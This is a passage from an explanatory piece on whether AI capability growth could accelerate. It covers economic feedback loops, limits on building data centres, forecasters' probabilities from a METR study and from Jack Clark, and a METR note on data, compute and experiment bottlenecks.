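Hardware is also unlikely to stay fixed. More capable systems bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, experiments and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that such economic loops make acceleration easier to reach, because their effects add to those of the research loop. A company could benefit from them long before AI visibly affected the economy. However, these loops are slower than the research loop, and much of the money currently comes from investors rather than revenue. They also depend on permission to build data centres, and local opposition stopped at least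 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

Forecasters give acceleration a substantial chance, though one below 50%. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert put a 20% chance on the growth of effective compute tripling by 2029, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. Clark's forecast is about a different event, because a system could build its successor alone and still take as long as people do now.

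Whitfill and Cunningham wrote in a note for METR that shortages of data, compute or experiments could each make an acceleration fizzle out. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They described their calibration as very loose and a first draft.
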